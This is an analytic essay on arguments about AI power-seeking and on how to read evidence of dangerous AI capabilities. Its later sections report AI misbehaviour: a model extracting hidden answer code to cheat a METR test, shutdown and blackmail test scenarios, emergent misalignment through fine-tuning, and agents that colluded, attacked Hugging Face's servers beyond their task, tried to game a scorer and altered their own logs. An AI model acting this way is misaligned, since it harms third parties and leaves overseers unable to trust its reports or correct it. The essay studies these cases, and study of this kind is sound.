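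Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a highly intelligent system could have a trivial aim. He also stated convergence more generally, arguing that certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Later writers used the idea of convergence as raw material for a newer concept, grouping these things under the heading of power. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that power plays little explicit part in Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's.

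Tarsney makes the claim precise using decision trees, in which the agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. The agent has a utility function $u$, which gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and always takes the branch with the highest expected utility. Nobody knows what a future agent will want, so Tarsney assumes $u$ is drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over any other.

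A small case shows how this works. Suppose that there are three outcomes, A, B and C. One branch leads only to A, and the other lets the agent choose between B and C. The agent takes the second branch unless A is the best of the three. Since each outcome is equally likely to be the best, it takes the second branch with probability 2/3. If the second branch leaves $n$ outcomes open instead of two, the probability is

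$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

Switching an agent off leads to one outcome. If staying on leaves 99 others within reach, an agent with random goals will prefer to stay on 99 times in 100, even if it feels no fear and has no wish to live.

If an agent could bring about everything from one position that it could from another, the first position is at least as good for every possible goal. Most choices don't offer such a clear comparison. A large fortune and a loyal army make different things possible, and which is more useful depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that counts as a convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options, so in many situations convergence doesn't help predict what the agent will do. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, presumably because an agent that can bring about almost anything gives up very little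 by being in that position.

The mathematics is sound whatever machines people build, but the random draw represents human ignorance about the agent's goals. Developers train a model rather than choosing its goals at random, and the training may make some goals far more likely than others. Inferring "this model will resist shutdown" directly from "most utility functions favour staying on" treats a description of what people don't know as a description of the model, which is the epistemic fallacy. Tarsney avoids it. He says the argument for catastrophe also needs the premises that developers can't be confident before release that training has removed the tendency, and that a superhuman agent that valued power would be dangerous. He isn't sure that giving AI the right goals will be hard.

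Tarsney also calls expected-utility maximisation a substantive assumption. The usual defence is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be led through a series of choices to a certain loss, so training would weed out such behaviour. He is sceptical of this. If trained systems don't choose consistently enough for a utility function to describe them, the theorem is still true but may not apply to them.

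Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

1. Some things would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. They would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Utility theory supports the first claim well. Thorstad objects to inferring the second from it because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the law. The third claim is even stronger, since few people who want money also want to rule the world.

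An AI system could lack such scruples because its training went wrong. Thorstad agrees that some error is likely, but a wrong goal can be harmless, as it would be in a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument requires a system that hardly minds disempowering people, or one that wants something else so much that it would disempower them anyway. The usual examples of bad training involve nothing close to this. One program, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys and, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that language models are less likely to make such mistakes because they have learned from human writing on almost everything. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure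 cancer fast, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

That exchange is weak evidence about conduct, because a model could explain why an action is wrong and still take it, just as a bank robber can usually explain why robbery is wrong. Thorstad's logical point still holds, and it is the important one here. The origin of instrumental convergence in utility theory doesn't discredit it, any more than Malthus's economics discredited Darwin. But the derivation also doesn't show that trained systems behave as the theory describes. To find out whether they do, researchers need tests such as those in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which include ordering a model to shut itself down and checking whether it obeys.

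### What the genealogists have found

Philosophers use "genealogy" to mean a history of an idea that is meant to change how people regard that idea. The TESCREAL account is a genealogy in this sense. In the paper behind DAIR's TESCREAL page, Gebru and Torres draw on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of projects and their funding, and historians' work on eugenics and transhumanism.

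Gebru and Torres draw a link to eugenics that runs from Francis Galton and his followers through transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed. Galton's generation wanted to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. From the 1990s, a second wave hoped to do this with genetic engineering and other technology, which could work within a single generation. Gebru and Torres also find a shared expectation of utopia or apocalypse, a preoccupation with IQ that goes back to the first eugenicists, and tens of billions of dollars from donors such as Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz.

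Letters, essays and financial records provide good evidence for the overlap of people, ideas and money. The evidence is weaker for the charge that discriminatory attitudes are "pervasive" in the community. Gebru and Torres support this charge partly with offensive statements by prominent members and with some members' support for Charles Murray, whom they accuse of scientific racism. Prominent people can influence a movement's attitudes, but measuring how common an attitude is among thousands of members would take something like a survey.

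Gebru and Torres's paper is mainly about why companies are trying to build AGI. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres presents the framework as an account of the "root causes" of the race rather than of its effects on society. Gebru and Torres allow that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views. They also report that some people who warn of extinction think the possible benefits are worth the danger. If their account is right, it gives some reason to worry more about the technology, because a company run by people who believe that AGI will bring paradise may accept hazards that a company interested only in profit would refuse.

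Bareis and colleagues used a different method on the academic literature. Their search of the two databases returned 233 publications. They removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, and at least two of the three reviewers read each remaining paper using a common coding sheet. Besides the spurious precision of the forecasts, they found that authors often shift from AI to AGI when they bring in consciousness or self-awareness, and then assume that machines will acquire these. They also found that authors who describe a sudden, unpredictable arrival rarely explain what to look out for. These findings are good evidence about the arguments in these papers and where they have gaps, but a conclusion can still be true when the argument for it has a gap.

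Grba's overview relies on other critics and on his own reading of Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Much of it concerns motives and taste, including a long complaint about the prose of science fiction writers. His best objection is that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world but never explains how such a program would come to exist. That objection is equally strong whether or not donors or novels influenced Bostrom.

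### Bhaskar's explanatory critique

Bhaskar thought that a social explanation of a belief could sometimes justify criticism of society, and he set out the conditions in *The Possibility of Naturalism* (1979). The economist Ehrbar, in *Annotations to Bhaskar’s Possibility of Naturalism*, reproduces the relevant chapter with comments. Bhaskar was arguing against the common view, usually traced to Hume, that no statement about how things are can imply anything about how they ought to be. He compressed his argument into a formula:

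$$T > P \;\cdot\; T \text{ exp } I(P) \;\rightarrow\; -V(O \rightarrow I(P))$$

Here $P$ is a belief and $T$ is a theory. In the first part, $T$ explains the relevant phenomena better than $P$ does, so $P$ is false. In the second, $T$ also explains why people hold the illusory belief, $I(P)$. The arrow leads to a negative value judgement on $O$, the social arrangement that makes them hold it. Bhaskar restated the argument in words in 1986, and Lacey quotes the restatement in *Neutrality in the Social Sciences*. The critic needs "adequate grounds for supposing P to be false" and for supposing that the source of the belief helps to explain it. Then, other things being equal, the critic must judge the source negatively and approve of rational action to remove it.

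Tobacco is a clearer example than Bhaskar's own, Marx's account of how capitalism makes people misunderstand it. In the 1950s many smokers believed that cigarettes did not cause lung cancer. By then, researchers in Britain and the United States had compared patients with and without the disease and found far more heavy smokers among those who had it. The cigarette companies, meanwhile, paid for publicity that cast doubt on the link. Anyone who had both evidence that the belief was false and an explanation of why people held it could reasonably condemn the companies' campaign for spreading a falsehood. If cigarettes had been harmless, the same publicity would have helped people to a true belief, and this particular complaint would have failed.

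Critics say that Bhaskar tacitly assumes a value, that truth is better than falsehood. He replies that nobody can argue about anything, facts included, without accepting it. That seems right, but his argument still depends heavily on the qualification "other things being equal". Bhaskar himself says that the conclusion becomes "change it" only if change is possible and nothing else matters more. A research community that produces one false belief and many true ones, for example, is probably worth keeping.

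Bhaskar didn't apply the argument to AI risk, but the application is straightforward. The belief is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and its source is the network of donors, forums and stories. The genealogists have gone some way towards showing that the network helps to explain the belief. But Bhaskar also requires grounds for thinking that the belief is false, and those have to come from studying AI systems and the world in which people use them, not from material about donors. Treating the explanation as proof that the belief is false would be the genetic fallacy again.

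Torres does offer an argument about the object. In Truthdig, Torres responds to the claim that even a tiny chance of extinction from AI deserves attention because so much is at stake. By that reasoning, Torres argues, nobody should sneeze if a stranger announces that the next sneeze will blow up the universe. The stranger has described no mechanism for this, and Torres makes the same complaint about predictions of death by superintelligence.

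This is the right kind of argument, but the comparison is too favourable to Torres. People know enough about sneezes to say that the stranger's claim is false, but they know much less about what future AI systems will be able to do. When so little is known, the lack of a known mechanism can show only that a prediction is unsupported, whereas Bhaskar asked for grounds to think it false. Bareis and colleagues are in a similar position, since they hold that nobody can prove or disprove these futures. If they are right, nobody can complete an explanatory critique of the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. A critique of a narrower claim might still succeed, such as the claim that AI *will* permanently disempower humanity by 2100, which goes far beyond the evidence.

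Bhaskar also holds that a critic of ideology should have a theory that can explain itself, or at least be included in its own account, which critics often forget. A genealogist who attributes the fear of AI to funding and group loyalty should be ready to say what funding and loyalties led to their own genealogy.

### Dismissals and commercial interest

The same test applies to people who dismiss the warnings. Investors in AI companies may lose money if governments slow the technology down, which could lead some of them to think the danger is small. But even if Marc Andreessen's investments fully explained his lack of alarm, he could still be right. To complete Bhaskar's argument against him, a critic would need reasons other than his investments to think the danger is real.

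People who worry about AI sometimes cite the cigarette companies as a precedent, but that case depended on medical evidence. Once the evidence had shown that a belief about smoking was false, the companies' interests explained why it had lasted so long. Without the evidence, those interests would have shown only that the companies had a motive.

A speaker's commercial interest also tells us little about whether a danger is real, because it can explain both warnings and dismissals. A company might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or play it up to make its product look powerful. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

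It may still give the listener reason to be careful. Bhaskar distinguishes conscious distortion, such as lying, from half-conscious distortion, such as wishful thinking and special pleading, and from distortion that people are quite unaware of. He doubts that declaring one's values at the start of a study cures the last kind, because people can't declare a bias they don't know they have. A declaration of financial interests has the same limit, since it reveals that the speaker owns shares but not how owning them has affected the speaker's judgement.

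### Losing a reason without gaining a refutation

A genealogist can concede all of this and still have a good reply. Suppose somebody reads ten past three from a clock that stopped last week, and by luck that is the correct time. Their belief is true, but once they learn that the clock has stopped, they no longer have any reason to hold it. The philosopher John Pollock called such information an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. A rebutting defeater, such as a working clock that shows four, is evidence against the belief itself.

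On this view, learning the history of AI risk ideas could be like learning that a clock has stopped, which removes the reason to trust the time it shows. If the AI risk community would have predicted catastrophe whatever AI systems were like, its prediction gives an outsider no reason to expect one. This argument doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, because it leaves open whether the prediction is true.

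Probability theory makes the point more precise. How much a warning should move a listener depends on how much likelier people were to issue it if the danger is real than if it isn't:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{danger} \mid \text{warning})}{\Pr(\text{no danger} \mid \text{warning})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{danger})}{\Pr(\text{no danger})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{warning} \mid \text{danger})}{\Pr(\text{warning} \mid \text{no danger})}$$

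If the community would have issued the warning with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger was real, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the warning should not change the listener's estimate of the danger. Suppose instead that the probability was 0.9 with a real danger and 0.3 without one. The ratio is then 3, and a listener who began at 10% should move to 25%. These figures are invented, but they show that debunking can weaken a warning as evidence without making it worthless. In most communities, warnings depend partly on whether the danger is real.

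Even a complete success would only return the listener to 10%, not to zero. Concluding that AI is safe requires separate evidence, and the people who say it is safe may also hold that view regardless of whether it is true.

To show that belief in AI risk is insensitive to the facts, a critic would have to examine whether it changes when the facts do. The existing genealogies weren't designed to do this. They show that the community influenced people, but evidence may have influenced the community. Researchers could test the claim more directly by asking believers to write down in advance which test results would lower their estimates, then seeing whether the estimates fall when those results come in. They could also give the same test records to specialists with and without ties to the community and compare their conclusions, or check whether laboratories that depend on AI safety donors report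 dangerous behaviour more often than others that run the same tests. A critic would have a strong case if the estimates never fell, only people with ties to the community found the records alarming, and the donor-dependent laboratories reported dangerous behaviour more often.

How people treat disappointing results would matter too. *Institutional AI* cites a review that found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking in the AI systems of its time, and adds that the systems probably weren't sophisticated enough yet. This explanation could be a way of protecting the theory from every possible failure, or it could be a prediction that more sophisticated systems should show the behaviour. Which it is depends on whether the theory's defenders will say how sophisticated a system has to be, and will give the theory up if systems pass that point without seeking power.

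The evidence so far is mixed. The forecasts that Bareis and colleagues reviewed contain few references to anything that could have turned out otherwise, so a reader who relied on them alone should probably discount them heavily. But Torres once found the arguments for doom "somewhat convincing" and later rejected them after considering how an AGI could kill everyone. Thorstad and Tarsney work on the same concept but disagree about how much it shows. So people in this debate can change their minds for reasons, though most of these reasons were arguments rather than discoveries about machines.

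Whether the debunking argument succeeds also depends on which claim a person believes and why. A reader who works through the case of the three outcomes can see that most goals favour keeping options open without relying on Omohundro's word, so his friends and funders are irrelevant. A politician who repeats a warning because famous scientists signed it is relying on their word, and needs to know whether they would have signed it anyway. Researchers who test a model themselves don't have to trust the community's forecasts, but they may have got their ideas of what to test for and what counts as a dangerous result from that community.

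## What evidence shows that an AI system has a dangerous power

Suppose a model breaks into a test network and a log records the break-in. Bhaskar's three domains fit this case well, though they were not designed for it. The model's ability to break in is a power, and the break-in is an event in which the model exercises that power. Researchers seldom watch the event as it happens, so they usually experience only the log or a score calculated from it. A model can have the ability without ever using it, and it can break in without the break-in appearing in the log. A faulty log can also show a break-in that never happened. Researchers therefore have to infer the event from the record and the power from the event, and either inference can be wrong.

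### What it means to say that a model can do something

Machine learning researchers often define a capability by its results. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as "a regularity in model behavior" that appears once researchers have grouped similar test questions. This has a practical benefit, since a model can fail a single question because the wording was ambiguous or the software misread its answer. But it also applies Hume's view of causal laws to a machine. Taken strictly, it implies that a model has no capabilities until somebody tests it.

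Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Their example is whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may have the ability and still fail in a badly lit room. He could also pass a test without the ability, by memorising those particular vases or by picking out the ones in the worst condition, if those happen to be the forgeries.

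"Trying" needs a definition that doesn't depend on a machine having a will. For Harding and Sharadin, a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at that task. They suggest testing this by changing the input. The output should change when the change matters to the task, and only then. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for the sum of 23 and 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 will change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" won't. If the user had first told it to answer 57 to everything, changing the numbers would make no difference, and its correct answer would be no evidence that it can add.

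The full definition also includes background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. A model has a capability if it reliably succeeds when it tries under some set of these conditions. A tester should therefore test the model under several sets of conditions, discard the answers that weren't attempts, and see how often the rest succeed.

Most of this agrees with Bhaskar. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that stops every harmful output before it reaches the user. They say the model keeps its general ability, although the product people use can't do the harmful thing. Bhaskar would say much the same about gravity when a magnet keeps an object from falling.

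Harding and Sharadin define a capability by what would happen if the model tried, while Bhaskar's account looks to what in the model's structure would make it happen. The difference matters when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think that such training usually makes a model try less often without changing its ability. If the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, many people would say it had lost the ability, even though it might still succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure whether it would. On Bhaskar's account, the model still has the power, even if it never uses it, unless the training destroyed the parts of the network that would have produced the harmful output. Researchers can sometimes find out by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples. If a small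 amount of fine-tuning brings the behaviour back, the ability was probably there all along.

Reliability is a more awkward requirement for dangerous powers. Harding and Sharadin include it to exclude luck, because a program that produced random text could in principle write anything. But a system that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous if it can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

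$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A system that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by letting the required reliability depend on the capability. For break-ins, the required reliability should probably be low, especially if an operator can run many copies of the same model.

### One model with three time horizons

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It used a "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time people would need for tasks that the AI succeeds at 50% of the time. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the AI can run.

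Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
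| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Every row uses the same model and logs, and only the scoring rule changes. This somewhat supports the strong constructivist claim that the machine contains no quantity for a better instrument to find. A time horizon seems more like a school grade than a density, since it depends on which tasks somebody selected and how long people took to do them.

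A chemist could compare mercury with either water or alcohol and convert one figure into the other, because both describe the same property of the metal. The three time horizons can't be converted this way, because they measure different things. Counting cheats as successes shows how often Sol gets a passing result by any means. Counting them as failures shows how often it gets one by permitted means, but may underestimate Sol's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding them is closest to what Harding and Sharadin recommend, because it keeps only the genuine attempts. But they also warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts, and discarding the cheats left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

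METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing systems at software and research. That conclusion seems reasonable, though it depends partly on OpenAI's own numbers. OpenAI's staff also had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

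The cheating is also evidence of a different ability. A model that finds a weakness in a test environment has failed the programming task, but it has shown that it can find weaknesses in software other people built, which may matter more for AI risk. So METR's logs support the claim that Sol can get around some restrictions, even though they don't support a precise time horizon. They are less informative about how often Sol would do so elsewhere, because METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect the rate of cheating.

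### The model and the software around it

A language model can't play a game without a harness, which is software that passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

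The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two best scores also used different settings for how much reasoning the model does, so comparing the harnesses at the same setting is fairer.

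| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. Journalists often missed the difference between the harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

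On Harding and Sharadin's view, the power to solve these games belongs to Astra rather than to Astra plus the adapter. They identify a model with its trained parameters and architecture, and count most other software as background conditions. A capability requires only that the model succeed under some conditions, so the 99.9% shows what Astra can do, and the 62.7% is like Kevin's performance in a dark room. This seems right as long as the harness mainly preserves what the model has already worked out, since a person who kept losing their train of thought between moves would also play worse.

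But Harding and Sharadin also say that once the surrounding software becomes complex enough, it is better to treat the model and software together as a new model. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

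Gunpowder suggests that a power can belong to a combination while one part has a structure that contributes to it, so we need not choose between the two descriptions. The whole mixture has the power to explode. Charcoal alone only burns slowly, but it has a structure, which sand lacks, that lets it contribute to an explosion. Similarly, Astra with the adapter has the power to solve the games, and Astra has a structure that lets it do so when it has the adapter.

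Researchers can estimate how much each part contributes by changing one at a time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on retained reasoning and condensed conversations for the older Sol. If the tripling applied to Sol's score of 7.8%, Sol would have reached about 23%, far below Astra with similar help. This comparison is rough and relies on the developer's own claim, but it suggests that the adapter alone doesn't account for most of Astra's score.

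Safety usually depends on what the whole system can do, because that is what people deploy. A low score with a simple harness is weak evidence that a model is harmless, because somebody may write a better harness next month without retraining the model. A high score is good evidence of what that model and harness can do together in the tested conditions, which here are games with fixed rules and a definite goal.

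### Safety tests as experiments

Safety testers do both jobs that Bhaskar gives an experimenter. They write prompts and supply tools to get a model to use an ability, and they may remove safeguards that would otherwise block it. METR, for example, had access to a "railfree" version of Sol, presumably one without some of its usual restrictions. If a model then breaks into a test network, the testers have brought about the break-in by creating the conditions for it, but it would be strange to say that they brought about the ability, which the model already had.

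The argument is weaker here than it was for the coin and the feather, because a model, unlike a feather, can follow a tester's instructions, including some the tester may not mean to give. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The psychologist Herb Terrace at first thought his chimpanzee Nim was learning to form sentences. When he studied recordings of the sessions, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

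Something similar may have happened with AI. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't. In another test, a model blackmailed a fictional employee after reading in an email that he was having an affair. The experimenters acknowledged that their scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal. Most papers on scheming come from a small, close-knit group of researchers who expect very powerful AI soon, and Summerfield and colleagues worry that this group may read too much into such results.

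This objection is much stronger against some claims than others. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a capability, the ability to do something, from a propensity, the tendency to attempt it. A model may try to avoid shutdown without knowing the right commands, or it may know them and never use them. In Bhaskar's terms, a propensity is probably also a causal power, because it depends on the model's structure and can exist without being exercised. But it is a power to begin an action, not to succeed at it. The blackmail test shows that the model can write a threatening message that fits the circumstances. It provides little evidence of how often the model would do so in an ordinary office.

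Better controls would help separate a model's propensity from the effects of the test scenario. If a model were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better, nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between them. Summerfield and colleagues argue that some shutdown tests have the same structure, because the model receives instructions both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. Researchers could run both versions. If the model ignored the dessert instruction as often as the shutdown instruction, the result would be about conflicting instructions in general. If it ignored the shutdown instruction much more often, researchers would need to explain what was different about shutdown. Even the first result would matter to an engineer, who needs to know that a system sometimes ignores an order to stop, whatever the reason.

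Some results hold up under this kind of scrutiny. One study reported that models hacked a chess program to avoid losing, but some of the unexpected moves it counted as hacking could have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the claim for OpenAI's o3, because it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games. They conclude that the studies they reviewed, all from 2025 or earlier, don't support strong claims about scheming either way. They don't think scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

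They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. The comparison is a good reason not to infer desires from a performance. It is less reassuring about what the model might do, because a model playing a burglar may have a real internet connection, whereas an actor's gun is a prop.

A different problem arises if a model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models can. Earlier evidence was weaker. Researchers had shown models transcripts of conversations and asked which came from tests, and the models did better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without being able to tell whether its own computer is indoors. That objection applies less easily to GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR observed substantial "situational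 awareness" in the model and reasoning about its own test environment.

Unlike a feather in a physics demonstration, an AI model may respond to signs that it is being tested. When it does, the tester hasn't closed the system, because those signs are one more cause inside the apparatus. They may be missing when people use the model for real work. A model that detects a test could look safer than it is if it behaves well in response. It could also look more dangerous than it is if it treats the scenario as a story in which the machine is supposed to misbehave.

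METR found Sol's cheating partly reassuring, because the misbehaviour was easy to see and OpenAI reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR says it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This worry is legitimate only if some evidence could remove it. Otherwise it repeats the mistake of Molière's doctor, by assuming a hidden power that no good behaviour could count against. If a model recognises a test, a clean result should change an observer's estimate very little, because a safe model and a deceptive one would both produce it. The result should count for much more if the model can't recognise the test. METR also thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether training had taught models to evade monitoring.

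### Tracing a behaviour to the model's structure

Researchers can also alter part of a model's internals and see whether its behaviour changes. This evidence comes closer to what Bhaskar asks for, because it connects the power to a structure inside the model.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws and found that it began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause. They worked at OpenAI, so they could examine the inside of the model:

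1. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on the correct answers and on the incorrect ones.
2. They gave the copies 44 test prompts and used another GPT-4o model to grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. The researchers also checked samples by hand.
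3. They compared the internal activity of the model before and after fine-tuning. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into simpler components called features. There were 2.1 million of them.
4. They took the 1,000 features that had become most active and artificially strengthened each one in the original model. They kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.

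The copies trained on incorrect advice became misaligned, but those trained on correct advice did not. A copy trained on bad advice about cars, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. One of the ten features, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was especially powerful. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Fine-tuning on just 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

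Intervening in both directions is important because a feature could become more active whenever a model is misaligned without influencing its answers, as a thermometer rises with a fever without causing it. Here the researchers changed the feature and the answers changed. They chose the name "toxic persona" after reading the texts that activate the feature, so the name is a transitive object. Strengthening the feature would have had the same effect on the model under any other name.

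A strong enough push in almost any direction might disturb a model enough to produce strange answers, especially when researchers select the most effective of a thousand pushes. The limit on incoherent answers weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares its interventions with matched random ones. It also identifies the relevant part of the model's internal activity before anyone has made the model misaligned. This supports the view that the fine-tuning exploited something already in the model, as we would expect from Bhaskar's account of powers.

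The effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models either. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with public parameters. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and intervening on features returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Fiction may therefore be among the causes of the mechanism, which would not make the mechanism any less real.

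These studies are strong evidence that some models contain structures that can produce malicious answers across many subjects. They don't show that the models are good at doing harm, since suggesting a bank robbery takes no skill. They also don't show how often the behaviour would arise in normal use. Wang and colleagues mostly used artificial data full of deliberate errors. When they fine-tuned models on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent.

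### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test, its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents try to break into designated pieces of software. Hugging Face was not one of the designated targets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined the attack and got into the company's servers.

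METR's best explanation is that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents soon found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Stealing answers would therefore have gained them little, whereas information about the scorer could have been valuable. The agents' activity against Hugging Face also fell when it produced nothing useful about the scorer, though many of their runs had ended by then too. OpenAI hadn't actually included a check on how the agents got their answers.

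The agents' reasoning also shows that they had recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined anyway, saying that it would help the group's research and that they should help their "peers". This reasoning may not reflect what produced their behaviour, so it helps that METR's explanation also fits what they did. A direct test would repeat the episode with agents that knew how the scorer worked and check whether they still attacked. METR couldn't run this test because it had no access to the main model involved.

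The records are partly unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had altered parts of the record so that it showed a different command from the one that had run. The record therefore differed from the event, and the systems under investigation had caused the difference. The tampering METR found was small in scale, but METR can't rule out that it missed more. It also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. There is still little doubt that the attack happened, because Hugging Face independently reported when it had cut the agents off, and the transcripts match its report.

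The incident is better evidence of a dangerous power than a test in which the experimenters write the crime into the scenario, because the target was real and nobody had told the agents to attack it. Summerfield and colleagues could still say that the test created the pressure, since many agents had an impossible task and a score to achieve. They would be right, and this limits what the incident shows about propensity in ordinary use. It doesn't weaken the evidence of capability, because the agents still had to find a way in.

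The power may have belonged to the group rather than to any single agent. METR thinks the agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. If the power did belong to the group, testing one isolated copy would have missed it, just as testing charcoal alone would miss gunpowder's power to explode.

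In this incident, access to somebody else's servers was useful for passing a test, which is a small example of the instrumental reasoning that Omohundro described. It doesn't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake. The strongest claim that Thorstad distinguishes, about a permanent loss of human control, needs much more evidence than this. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The persona studies found a mechanism for behaviour that was mostly bad advice, but nobody has yet published a comparable explanation, tested by intervention, for the attack on Hugging Face.

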